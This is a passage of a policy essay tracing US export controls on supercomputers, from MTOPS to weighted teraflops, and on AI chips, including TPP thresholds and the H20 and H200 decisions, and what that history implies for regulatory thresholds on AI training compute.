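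GAO recorded no objection to this idea, but there are several. The list ranks machines by Linpack, so using it would have brought back the dependence on software. It also included clusters, so the limit would have risen as they improved. That might have been an advantage, because the limit would have reflected what people could build without permission. But some machines will always rank above any cutoff, so the government would have gone on controlling a few hundred of the fastest computers in the world whether or not they mattered to weapons programmes.

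### The formula

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments assessed the government's computing needs and benchmark results. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the departments identified a class of expensive, proprietary machines that the government could still control, and a formula to distinguish them from other computers. They started from the machines officials could hope to control, whereas earlier reformers had looked for a fair way to rate every computer.

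The advisory committee that had studied the alternatives in 2000 developed the formula. Its industry members had an interest in a measure that released mass-market machines from control, but the Defense and Energy departments also wanted the change.

To calculate APP, the exporter finds how many floating-point additions and multiplications each processor can complete in one clock cycle, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more. Multiplying by the clock rate gives the processor's peak rate, R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds up the results for all the processors:

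APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The calculation excludes whole-number arithmetic, arithmetic on short words and the loading of data from memory, and a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic rates zero however fast it is. Exporters still assume best-case performance, as they did under CTP, but they no longer discount the second and later processors. They can usually find everything they need in public data sheets.

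The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide works through the Cray X1E. Each processor has eight vector pipelines, and each pipeline completes one addition and one multiplication per cycle, which makes 16 operations. At 1.13 GHz the processor's peak is

16 × 1.13 billion = 18.1 billion operations per second, or 0.0181 trillion

and its rating is

0.9 × 0.0181 = 0.0163 WT

A machine with 16 of these processors rates 0.26 WT, and one with 1,024 rates about 16.6.

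An ordinary processor with the same peak would rate only 0.0054 WT, so the rating depends heavily on what counts as a vector processor. The definition requires built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight registers (the processor's own storage slots) that each hold 64 numbers or more. The X1E has 128 such registers. The multimedia circuits in mass-market chips also apply one instruction to several numbers, but the bureau ruled that they did not meet the definition. A chip whose registers were slightly too short would therefore be rated two-thirds lower, whatever its performance in practice.

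The bureau based the 0.9 weight for vector processors on the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on the applications it cared about, and on an analysis of results from Linpack, the benchmark that the committee could not apply to individual machines. The 0.3 weight was a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector machines over a representative range of applications.

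The weights made ordinary processors count for less, and the new limit of 0.75 WT was also looser than the old one. The table shows how many processors a machine needed to exceed each limit. The MTOPS figures are calculated for 64-bit arithmetic only, on the assumption that the processors share memory.

| Processor | Limit of 190,000 MTOPS | Limit of 0.75 WT |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E | 14 | 47 |
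| Opteron, on the manufacturer's own network | 49 | 481 |
| Opteron, in four-processor servers on Ethernet | no number | no number |

The new weights favoured ordinary processors, but the change also loosened the control on vector machines. A buyer could now get more than three times as many Cray processors without a licence, and almost ten times as many Opterons. The increase for Opterons was larger in practice, because the tenfold figure leaves out the chip's short-word operations, which a full MTOPS rating would have counted.

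Clusters on standard networks stayed outside the limit, as they had under CTP. The bureau wrote in its guide that APP had "restored the credibility" of the controls. APP ranked machines more accurately for scientific work, but officials also gained credibility because they no longer claimed to control machines that anyone could assemble.

### The proposal of 2005 and the rule of 2006

The United States and Japan jointly proposed the new measure to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005. Its working group on supercomputers recommended the measure in September, and the members accepted it unanimously in December. Japan was a natural partner because NEC also made vector supercomputers. One processor of NEC's SX-8 rated 0.0144 WT by the same formula, a little less than the Cray's. The two governments were therefore proposing to give the highest weight to machines made by American and Japanese companies.

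The Bureau of Industry and Security put the measure into American rules on 24 April 2006. Its main new limits were:

| What the limit covered | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for most countries | 190,000 | 0.75 |
| Software and technology for developing and producing computers | 75,000 | 0.04 |
| Foreign-made computers with controlled American chips, for Cuba, Iran and four other states | 28,000 | 0.002 |
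| Computers for those six states | 6 | 0.00001 |

The bureau said it had based the 0.75 limit on which machines the Defense and Energy departments bought and used, which ones the government could control, what tier 3 countries could already achieve, and fair treatment of comparable products. The limit took account of the Chinese clusters then on the Top 500 list. Exporters could ignore a standard network when rating a machine, but officials counted whole clusters when they chose the limit, something GAO had criticized them in 2000 for not doing.

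For the lower limits that the United States set alone, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The 6 MTOPS limit corresponded to an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. If the rule's four conversions of limits between 2,000 and 28,000 MTOPS are scaled up, the old main limit of 190,000 MTOPS would have come to between 0.014 and 0.048 WT, depending on the chip. The new main limit was 16 to 55 times as high.

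The bureau still relied on forecasts of chip performance. It justified the 0.04 WT level for software and technology by what chipmakers expected to produce by the end of 2007, and gave the example of a dual-core 4 GHz Itanium rated at 0.0384 WT. That rating requires each core to complete 16 operations per cycle, four times the number in the bureau's guide for the Itanium 2. With four operations per cycle, the chip would rate 0.0096 WT. The forecast either assumed a very different chip or contained a mistake. Intel never sold an Itanium that ran at 4 GHz.

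The bureau expected the new limit to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90 percent, which meant six fewer applications over the next six months.

### The limits since 2006

The 0.75 WT limit lasted just over five years. In 2000 the tier 3 limit had once lasted 14 weeks.

| In force | Limit (WT) | Agreed at Wassenaar | President's report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
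| 24 April 2006 | 0.75 | December 2005 | 3 February 2006 |
| 24 June 2011 | 1.5 | December 2009 | 7 February 2011 |
| 2 July 2012 | 3.0 | December 2011 | 16 March 2012 |

The United States took 18 months to adopt the first increase agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put many of the other changes from that meeting into effect but postponed the new computer limit because the president had not yet reported to Congress. During the delay, the 1998 act held American exporters to a tighter limit than the one the members had agreed, whereas in 2002 the United States had moved ahead of its partners.

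The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) states that the increase was meant to keep the leading machines under control while releasing older ones. By then the limit for embargoed and sanctioned states had finally risen too, to 0.0128 WT, which was about the rating of eight Opteron cores and more than a thousand times the 2006 limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the 2012 increase in more detail in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). It said that two leading manufacturers had announced eight-core processors in spring 2010. The bureau expected these chips to spread through large systems as fast as four-core chips had in 2009, and to raise ratings with no other change in design.

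Officials had justified increases in 1999 and 2000 in much the same way, but now the limit was much further above ordinary products. An eight-core chip that completed four operations per core per cycle at 2.5 GHz would rate 0.024 WT. A manufacturer would have had to connect 63 of them with its own network to exceed even the old limit of 1.5 WT. Officials were raising the limit to keep up with the parts used in supercomputers, although the servers that most companies bought were far below it.

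The 2012 rule also required exporters to add together all the processors and accelerators that work at the same time on one chip. Accelerators are specialised processors, such as graphics chips, that do heavy arithmetic for the main processor. In 2006 the bureau had used a server with an accelerator as a hypothetical example. It rated a four-core processor attached to an accelerator with 64 arithmetic engines at 0.0864 WT, with almost nine-tenths coming from the accelerator. By 2012 such machines were common enough to need a rule.

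The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) raised the limit again in August 2014. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it once more in September 2016, after a presidential report on 1 June. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) changed the computer entry again on 14 March 2023. The limit since then is usually given as 70 WT, about 93 times the 2006 level. By that figure, the limit doubled about every 31 months between 2006 and 2023, half as fast as the civilian limit for tier 3 rose between 1996 and 2002.

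A machine without vector processors needs a peak of about 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second to reach 70 WT. A server chip with 64 cores, each completing 16 operations per cycle at 2.5 GHz, was ordinary by the early 2020s. It rates 0.77 WT, so a computer with one such chip would have exceeded the 2006 limit. To exceed 70 WT, a manufacturer would have to connect 92 of these chips with its own network, making a small supercomputer that fills perhaps two racks.

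Accelerators can reach 70 WT in a much smaller machine. A server with eight of them would exceed that level if each completed more than about 29 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and the fastest accelerators had passed that speed by 2022. But much AI work uses numbers shorter than 64 bits, which APP does not count, and since 2022 the United States has set separate limits for AI chips.

### What the government gave up

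In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned CTP as a way of rating computers but kept the control. It moved the formula from the computer chapter of the control list to the electronics chapter, because some rules on microprocessors still used it. It also deleted the section of the regulations devoted to high-performance computers, partly because owners of personal computers had kept asking about rules that no longer applied to them.

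Computers stayed on the control list, and most of the old requirements still applied to sales above the new limit to tier 3 countries. The exporter needed a licence and had to submit a security safeguard plan signed by the user. Exporters still kept records for visits after delivery, and nationals of the six embargoed or sanctioned states still could not use computers exported under the licence exception.

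The control affected few sales well before the formula changed. In fiscal year 2005 Commerce approved 13 licences for computers, compared with 395 for high-performance computers ten years earlier. Those 13 licences covered nearly $4.4 million of exports, out of total computer exports of about $46.5 billion. Successive increases in the MTOPS limit had already ended the licence requirement for nearly everything that companies wanted to sell, so the change to APP removed only a handful of the remaining cases. The bureau warned that this relief might shrink as faster systems came on the market.

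The statute also continued to use CTP. McLoughlin and Fergusson had warned in January 2006 that Congress might have to approve a new measure, but the president simply reported the new limit in WT and the rule took effect. When the bureau doubled the limit in 2012, it still cited the 1998 act's requirement to report any change in the "composite theoretical performance level", but gave the new level in weighted teraflops.

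## Numerical limits on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States again made licences for computing hardware depend on a calculated speed, this time for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied mainly to China. The government had already sent notices in late August limiting exports by Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of these chips, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The bureau's reasons for the rule included nuclear weapons design, as in the 1990s, and the use of AI for military decisions and surveillance of Chinese citizens.

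The bureau could not simply reuse APP, a 64-bit measure, because AI work mostly uses shorter numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the fastest 2025 chips from AMD and Nvidia. AMD's was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic but 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, so APP would have given two similar AI chips very different ratings.

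### Total processing performance

The new measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each. The bureau later named it total processing performance (TPP), and Del Sozzo and colleagues write it as

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here b is the bit length and MAC is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations.

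Take the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. It can do 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second:

2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

At 8 bits the H20 does twice as many operations and scores 2,368 again. In standard 32-bit arithmetic it scores 1,408. The exporter uses the highest result, so the H20's TPP is 2,368. As under CTP, the exporter assumes that every circuit works at once and uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. The calculation ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

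The two formulas treat short numbers very differently:

| Bits per number | Weight under CTP | Weight under TPP (64 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.125 |

Replacing one 64-bit operation with two 32-bit operations raised a CTP rating by a third but does not raise TPP. TPP also has no discount for chips with many computing elements. The H20 would have rated at least 55 million MTOPS under CTP for its 16-bit arithmetic alone, nearly 300 times the last MTOPS limit for a whole computer.

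### The rules beside those of the 1990s

| | Computers, 1996–2000 | AI chips, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter rates | the computer as shipped | each chip; a computer containing a listed chip is also controlled |
| Measure | CTP | operations × bits, plus the speed of links to other chips |
| Destinations | four tiers | mainly China |
| Buyers | separate limits for civilian and military buyers in tier 3 | one limit for everyone |
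| Usual decision | generally approve civilian sales | presume denial |
| Linked machines | not counted on standard networks | separate rule for supercomputers |

By 2022 the bureau no longer expected exporters to tell civilian from military buyers in China. It argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of pooling civilian and military technology, had made this too difficult. GAO had heard much the same complaint in 1998.

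The bureau also claimed authority over chips made in other countries with certain American software or technology, or in a factory built with it. It acted alone but promised to switch to a common control if an international forum adopted one. The Wassenaar Arrangement was unlikely to do so, since Russia is a member and, according to Lind and Mastanduno, has obstructed updates to the common lists.

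The bureau expected the new requirements for chips and the computers containing them to add 1,600 licence applications a year. In fiscal year 1995, Commerce received 459 applications for high-performance computers.

### Chips designed to fall under the limit

In 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had a rating of at least 4,800 and links that could move at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, excluding memory. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, noted that these figures almost exactly matched Nvidia's A100, then one of the most sought-after AI chips. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Officials set the 2022 limit slightly below the chip they wanted to stop, whereas officials around 2000 had set limits slightly above the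 machines they wanted to release.

Since a chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, a manufacturer could keep the computing speed and slow the links between chips. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Intel sold a reduced version of its Gaudi 2. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to make up for the slow links. Gupta and Reddie worried that the rule could also miss chips like the one the American company Cerebras made from an entire silicon wafer, which kept so much of the work on one chip that link speed hardly mattered.

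In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The criteria, as Del Sozzo and colleagues list them for 2025, reduce to three tests. A chip is controlled if it has:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

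Without the density tests, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the 4,800 performance threshold, and sold them together. Small chips made by advanced methods have high performance for their area, so they now fail the density tests.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with that TPP needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its performance density below 3.2. The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, and if the H20 uses all of it, its density is 2.9. In effect, Nvidia was selling one of the largest chips a factory can make, with most of its arithmetic capacity turned off.

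The 2023 change also applied to a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card for computer games. The card had slow links but a TPP above 4,800, and Nvidia replaced it in China with a slower model. Most AI chips above the limit are data-centre products costing thousands of dollars each, but a gaming card exceeded it within a year of the first rule.

TPP, like MTOPS, leaves out memory speed. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tighter controls, pointed out that the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, or running a finished model. Inference depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch data. Inference had also become part of building new models, because developers use finished models to generate training data. IFP wanted the bureau to add memory bandwidth to the criteria, as the Defense Department had considered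 doing in 2000.

### The limit on whole facilities

The 2022 rule also dealt with clusters of permitted machines, which the MTOPS limits had missed. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet by 64 with a 10-foot ceiling. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

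A seller that knows its goods will go into such a system in China needs a licence, and officials presume denial. The requirement covers chips far below the 4,800 limit, down to 8 trillion operations per second. It applies whether the system's network is proprietary or standard, a distinction that had determined how clusters were rated. The volume limit partly replaces the old exemption for ordinary networks. Two hundred thousand office computers across a city might together reach 200 petaflops, but they would take up too much space to qualify.

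The weak point of the bureau's new end-use rules is that they depend on what the seller knows. Buyers build the facility after delivery, and a seller who never learns how the chips are arranged has little to report. The bureau expected the rules to produce only five extra licence applications a year.

IFP argued that Chinese companies had probably already broken the rule with H20s. It calculated that about 2,700 of the chips, each rated at 74 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit mode, reach 200 petaflops. In standard servers, with four servers to a rack and aisles between the racks, they would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, well inside the limit.

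IFP first cited the size of the orders as evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips. To stay legal, the companies would have had to spread the chips over almost 500 separate facilities. That would be odd, because AI training benefits from having many chips close together.

The second concerned Tencent, whose published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mentioned H20s. The model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. IFP calculated that this would have taken four to nine months with fewer than 2,700 H20s. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months. IFP conceded that Tencent's instructions covered only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its initial training.

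The result depends on the number format used. The 74 trillion figure is for a format that Nvidia calls TensorFloat-32, which carries fewer digits than standard single precision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the H20 does 44 trillion operations per second, so a facility would need about 4,500 chips to qualify as a supercomputer. By IFP's layout these would still fit within the volume limit, taking up about 25,000 cubic feet, and the reported orders would still fill nearly 300 such facilities. But the shortest legal training time for Tencent's model would drop to between two and a half and five months, which is less suspicious. The argument from the size of the orders is therefore stronger, though it assumes that companies built these data centres in the usual way, and nobody had inspected them.

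The definition also does not specify whether cooling equipment or floor space counts towards the volume. On one reading, a buyer could keep a system outside the definition by spacing the racks about two to three times as loosely, which would require longer cables.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 sales to China. IFP took this as confirmation that the exports broke the supercomputer rule. But under the 2022 rule, officials may require a licence when they see "an unacceptable risk" that goods will end up in a supercomputer, so the restriction did not establish that anyone had built one. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

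The larger change concerned the H200, which has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. On 8 December 2025, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X there, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The government also raised tariffs on chips at the same thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

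The rule did not change which chips need a licence. In January 2026 an exporter still needed one to send an H200 to China, but had a realistic chance of getting it. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of about 20,900. The new threshold was therefore less than half a percent above the TPP of one of the two chips it was meant to release, compared with a margin of 8 percent in August 2000.

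Some of the conditions had no equivalent in the MTOPS rules. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, whereas computer exporters had rated their own products without any check. The exporter must list remote users in China and seven other countries, and show that sales to China will not delay American orders. The total TPP of a given chip shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States.

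The cap on quantity is the most interesting of these, because the 1990s limits restricted how fast each computer could be but never how many a country could buy. If buyers can join chips together, quantity matters at least as much as speed. The cap is loose, though, because it applies to each product separately and rises with American sales.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that, before the decision to allow H200 sales to China, the fastest Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the fastest one that China could buy. With the H200, they estimated, the ratio fell to 3.54, and the ratio of TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

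Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". In January it was unclear how many H200s China would take. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought China was rejecting them, while Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. Both could be true if the companies wanted chips that their government did not want them to buy.

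### Is the MTOPS pattern repeating?

In *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over that chip, the American technology policy analyst James Lewis recalls that buyers got around the MTOPS threshold by combining chips that fell below it, and that officials had to keep raising the threshold because chips kept improving. He adds that the earlier controls pushed China to build its own chip industry, and he expects the AI chip controls to end the same way. He would prefer that the United States capture the Chinese market.

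He is right about clusters, and the H20 orders suggest that buyers are again using more chips to make up for the limits on each one. His second point fits less well. The 4,800 limit did not change between October 2022 and January 2026, even though chips improved, with 16-bit speed doubling about every 17 months on Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures. The bureau tightened the criteria in 2023, whereas every change to the MTOPS limit between 1994 and 2002 was an increase. A stable limit proves little on its own, since the 7,000 MTOPS limit also lasted three and a half years. The claim about China's chip industry is the hardest to credit to MTOPS, because Commerce approved most applications and by 2001 hardly any sale to China needed one.

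The main counterargument is that the supply of leading chips is far more concentrated than the supply of computers was. In the 1990s several companies made good processors by the hundred thousand, and dealers sold them to anyone. China's best alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's output was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent by 2027. Even that output depended on foreign parts. According to IFP, Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of processor silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies and had stockpiled a year's supply of advanced memory. IFP thought this might be enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It applied Commerce's test of foreign availability and concluded that Huawei failed on quantity.

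China cannot easily remedy this by building factories, because the 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips. Lind and Mastanduno note that American strength in design software and manufacturing equipment gives Washington influence over what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sell to China. The performance a hostile buyer can get regardless of what the government does, which Goodman and colleagues called the lower bound in 1995, is rising more slowly than it did then. In 2026 it rose mainly because Washington chose to allow sales of the H200.

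Estimates of how much China gained depend on how the chips are compared. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peak figures and consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C. IFP puts the 910C at about 60 percent of the H100 in inference, a comparison closer to delivered performance. The gap between peak and delivered performance also made CTP a poor guide.

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who supply some of the best evidence of concentration, doubt that the gap will last. They point out that Chinese customers can rent banned chips in data centres abroad, and that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery failed to keep the technology from its rivals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western technology but fell behind because its economy could not absorb it, whereas Chinese companies are already building on what they get. They expect the controls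 to weaken as China adapts and as allies tire of the cost of enforcing them.

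## What the episode implies for thresholds on AI training compute

Limits on AI chips control what a developer can buy. Since 2023, governments have also set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations. New York has passed a law with the same threshold, which takes effect in January 2027. President Biden had used that number in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

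The duties mostly concern testing and disclosure. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), companies with models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU amended the act in July 2026 to postpone many other obligations, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties stayed on schedule.

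### Counting the whole run

CTP rated the speed of one machine, so buyers could link machines that were each below the limit. That evasion did the most damage to the MTOPS limits, but it doesn't work against a training threshold, which applies to the total number of operations however many machines share the work. An Nvidia A100 does up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10²⁵ operations would keep about 1,000 of them busy for a year, or about 4,000 for three months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their peak speed, but a chip that is waiting for data adds no operations. Spreading the job over more chips or using a slower network therefore leaves the count much the same.

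Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold closer to the MTOPS limits. According to Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies had to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second if the network links exceeded 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The order rated linked machines together, which Commerce had not done for standard networks in the 1990s, but a company could have avoided the reporting requirement by using slower links.

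In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) collect warnings that a company might train several models below the threshold and pool their outputs, or outsource part of the work. Ansari adds that a developer might use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or split a training run among several cloud providers. These are predictions, whereas Commerce's advisory committee reported in 1999 on clusters that people had already built.

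The EU closes some of these gaps by counting everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating artificial training data. Improvements after the main training run are harder to capture. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found such improvements could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. They suggest a safety buffer, setting the threshold below the level that worries the regulator. If that level were 10²⁶, the threshold would fall between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold is in that range, and the American states' threshold is above it.

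Training compute is also harder to check than CTP, which officials could recalculate from a computer's data sheet. Pistillo and colleagues report that there is no industry standard for measuring and reporting training compute. Ansari notes that the EU and American rules relied on figures reported by developers, which neither government had an independent technical way to verify. Cloud companies keep billing records of the chip-hours each customer used, but each company has records only for its own part of a run, and there are none for a developer that trains in its own data centre.

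### What an outdated number costs

Mistakes in setting the MTOPS limit were hard to undo. A limit that was too low made American manufacturers wait for a licence or lose a sale, and one that was too high meant a hostile buyer could get a machine that the United States could rarely recover.

If a training threshold is too low, developers have to test and report on models that pose little danger, and officials have to read the reports, but developers can still train and sell the models. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the burden on regulators grows with every model in scope. Only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by 2024. At a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, regulators would have spent most of their time on models that nobody considered extreme risks.

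If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may reach the public without the required tests. The EU can address this without changing the threshold, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). A company above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. Commerce had similar discretion in the 1990s, but below the limit it depended on exporters to recognise dangerous buyers, while the Commission can examine a model that is already on the market.

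Rival sellers matter less for thresholds on AI training than they did for export controls on computers. The EU's duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained, so foreign competitors gain no advantage in that market. Pistillo and colleagues warn that developers and cloud companies could move to places with looser rules. That would weaken a law that depends on where training happens, but a company that moved its data centre out of Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act if it kept its European customers.

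The political pressure may also be weaker, since a company that only has to file reports has less to gain from a higher threshold than one that cannot ship its product. That could change if a government required developers to get a permit before training above a certain level, as some American proposals would, because an outdated threshold would again block ordinary business.

### How soon a fixed line is passed

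The EU threshold was meant to cover the leading models, and the largest were already past it when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The threshold goes out of date when ordinary developers pass it as well.

According to a Lawfare essay, training compute for leading systems grew 350 million-fold over 13 years, which is about 4.5-fold a year, or one doubling every five and a half months. Ansari uses a doubling time of about six months. Both figures trace back to 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues, so they describe the years before the current thresholds and may not hold now.

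With a six-month doubling time, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 20 months. The civilian MTOPS limit for tier 3 doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes just over four years. To keep a training threshold at a constant distance from the largest models, officials would have to raise it about two and a half times as fast as American officials raised the MTOPS limit. The Americans were already raising that limit too fast to do the analysis that Congress had asked for.

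The trend is too imprecise to predict when models will cross each threshold. Extrapolating from GPT-4 gives a model above 10²⁶ FLOP in spring 2024, but Pistillo and colleagues knew of none in their 2025 article. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may have passed 10²⁶ without disclosing it, since many keep their training compute secret.

The number of models above the EU line is better evidence of obsolescence. Around the time of the agreement, the line covered a few models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. If training compute kept growing at the earlier rate, that increase would offset about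 20 months of growth, but by October 2026 the threshold was already 34 months old.

### Better algorithms

MTOPS limits became outdated only because they came to cover too many machines. A training compute threshold can also come to cover too few models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock (2024) expect any threshold of this kind to have both faults soon after it takes effect. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above the threshold, including models that are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, models below it become as capable as those the rule was written for. In their example from image recognition, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

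This 200-fold drop combines the two effects. Winter and Bullock put the growth in computing power per dollar at one doubling about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. Better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of 50, so the number of operations needed halved about every eight and a half months. If both this rate and the six-month doubling applied to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would have had to move as follows by October 2026:

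| What officials want the threshold to do | Rate of change | Level needed after 34 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the same distance from the largest models | doubles every 6 months | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cover every model with the abilities of late 2023 | halves every 8.5 months | about 6 × 10²³ |

The two levels differ by a factor of about 800. The lower one is less certain, because photograph classification is a small, old task, and progress on it may not match progress on general-purpose models. But slower progress would narrow the gap, not close it, and officials would still have to choose which of the two purposes the threshold should serve.

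Goodman and colleagues described half of this problem in 1995, when they found that better methods kept lowering the minimum computing power needed for a military task. For training compute, Pistillo and colleagues discuss a proposal to count "effective compute", which would adjust the total for progress in algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. There is no agreed way to calculate this, since the result depends on which test of ability is used to measure efficiency. Like the index that Sandia suggested for computers, effective compute would also leave out changes in the danger itself, such as a new defence against misuse.

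*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how governments might build treaty rules into AI chips, defends a threshold that rises as the largest models grow. It argues that those with the most computing power will stay ahead even as algorithms improve, and can use their better models to develop countermeasures against weaker ones. On this view, a government can let older capabilities spread and concentrate on the newest.

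The argument depends on defenders being able to protect against what the older models can do. Nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt that they can. Designing a simple warhead took a computer of at most a few thousand MTOPS, and the warhead was no less dangerous once American laboratories had computers a thousand times as fast. Biological weapons could be a similar case. Pistillo and colleagues cite experts who expect thresholds for biology and cybersecurity to mark a fixed level of risk, which would change only if defences improved.

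Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of organisms. Because of the word "primarily", a developer could have trained a model on every known protein sequence and avoided the lower threshold by mixing in enough other data, as long as the training stayed under the general threshold of 10²⁶. Checking the mixture would also have been difficult. Commerce had similar trouble with the MTOPS limit for military buyers, because the government can enforce a rule for a category only as well as it can identify who or what belongs in it.

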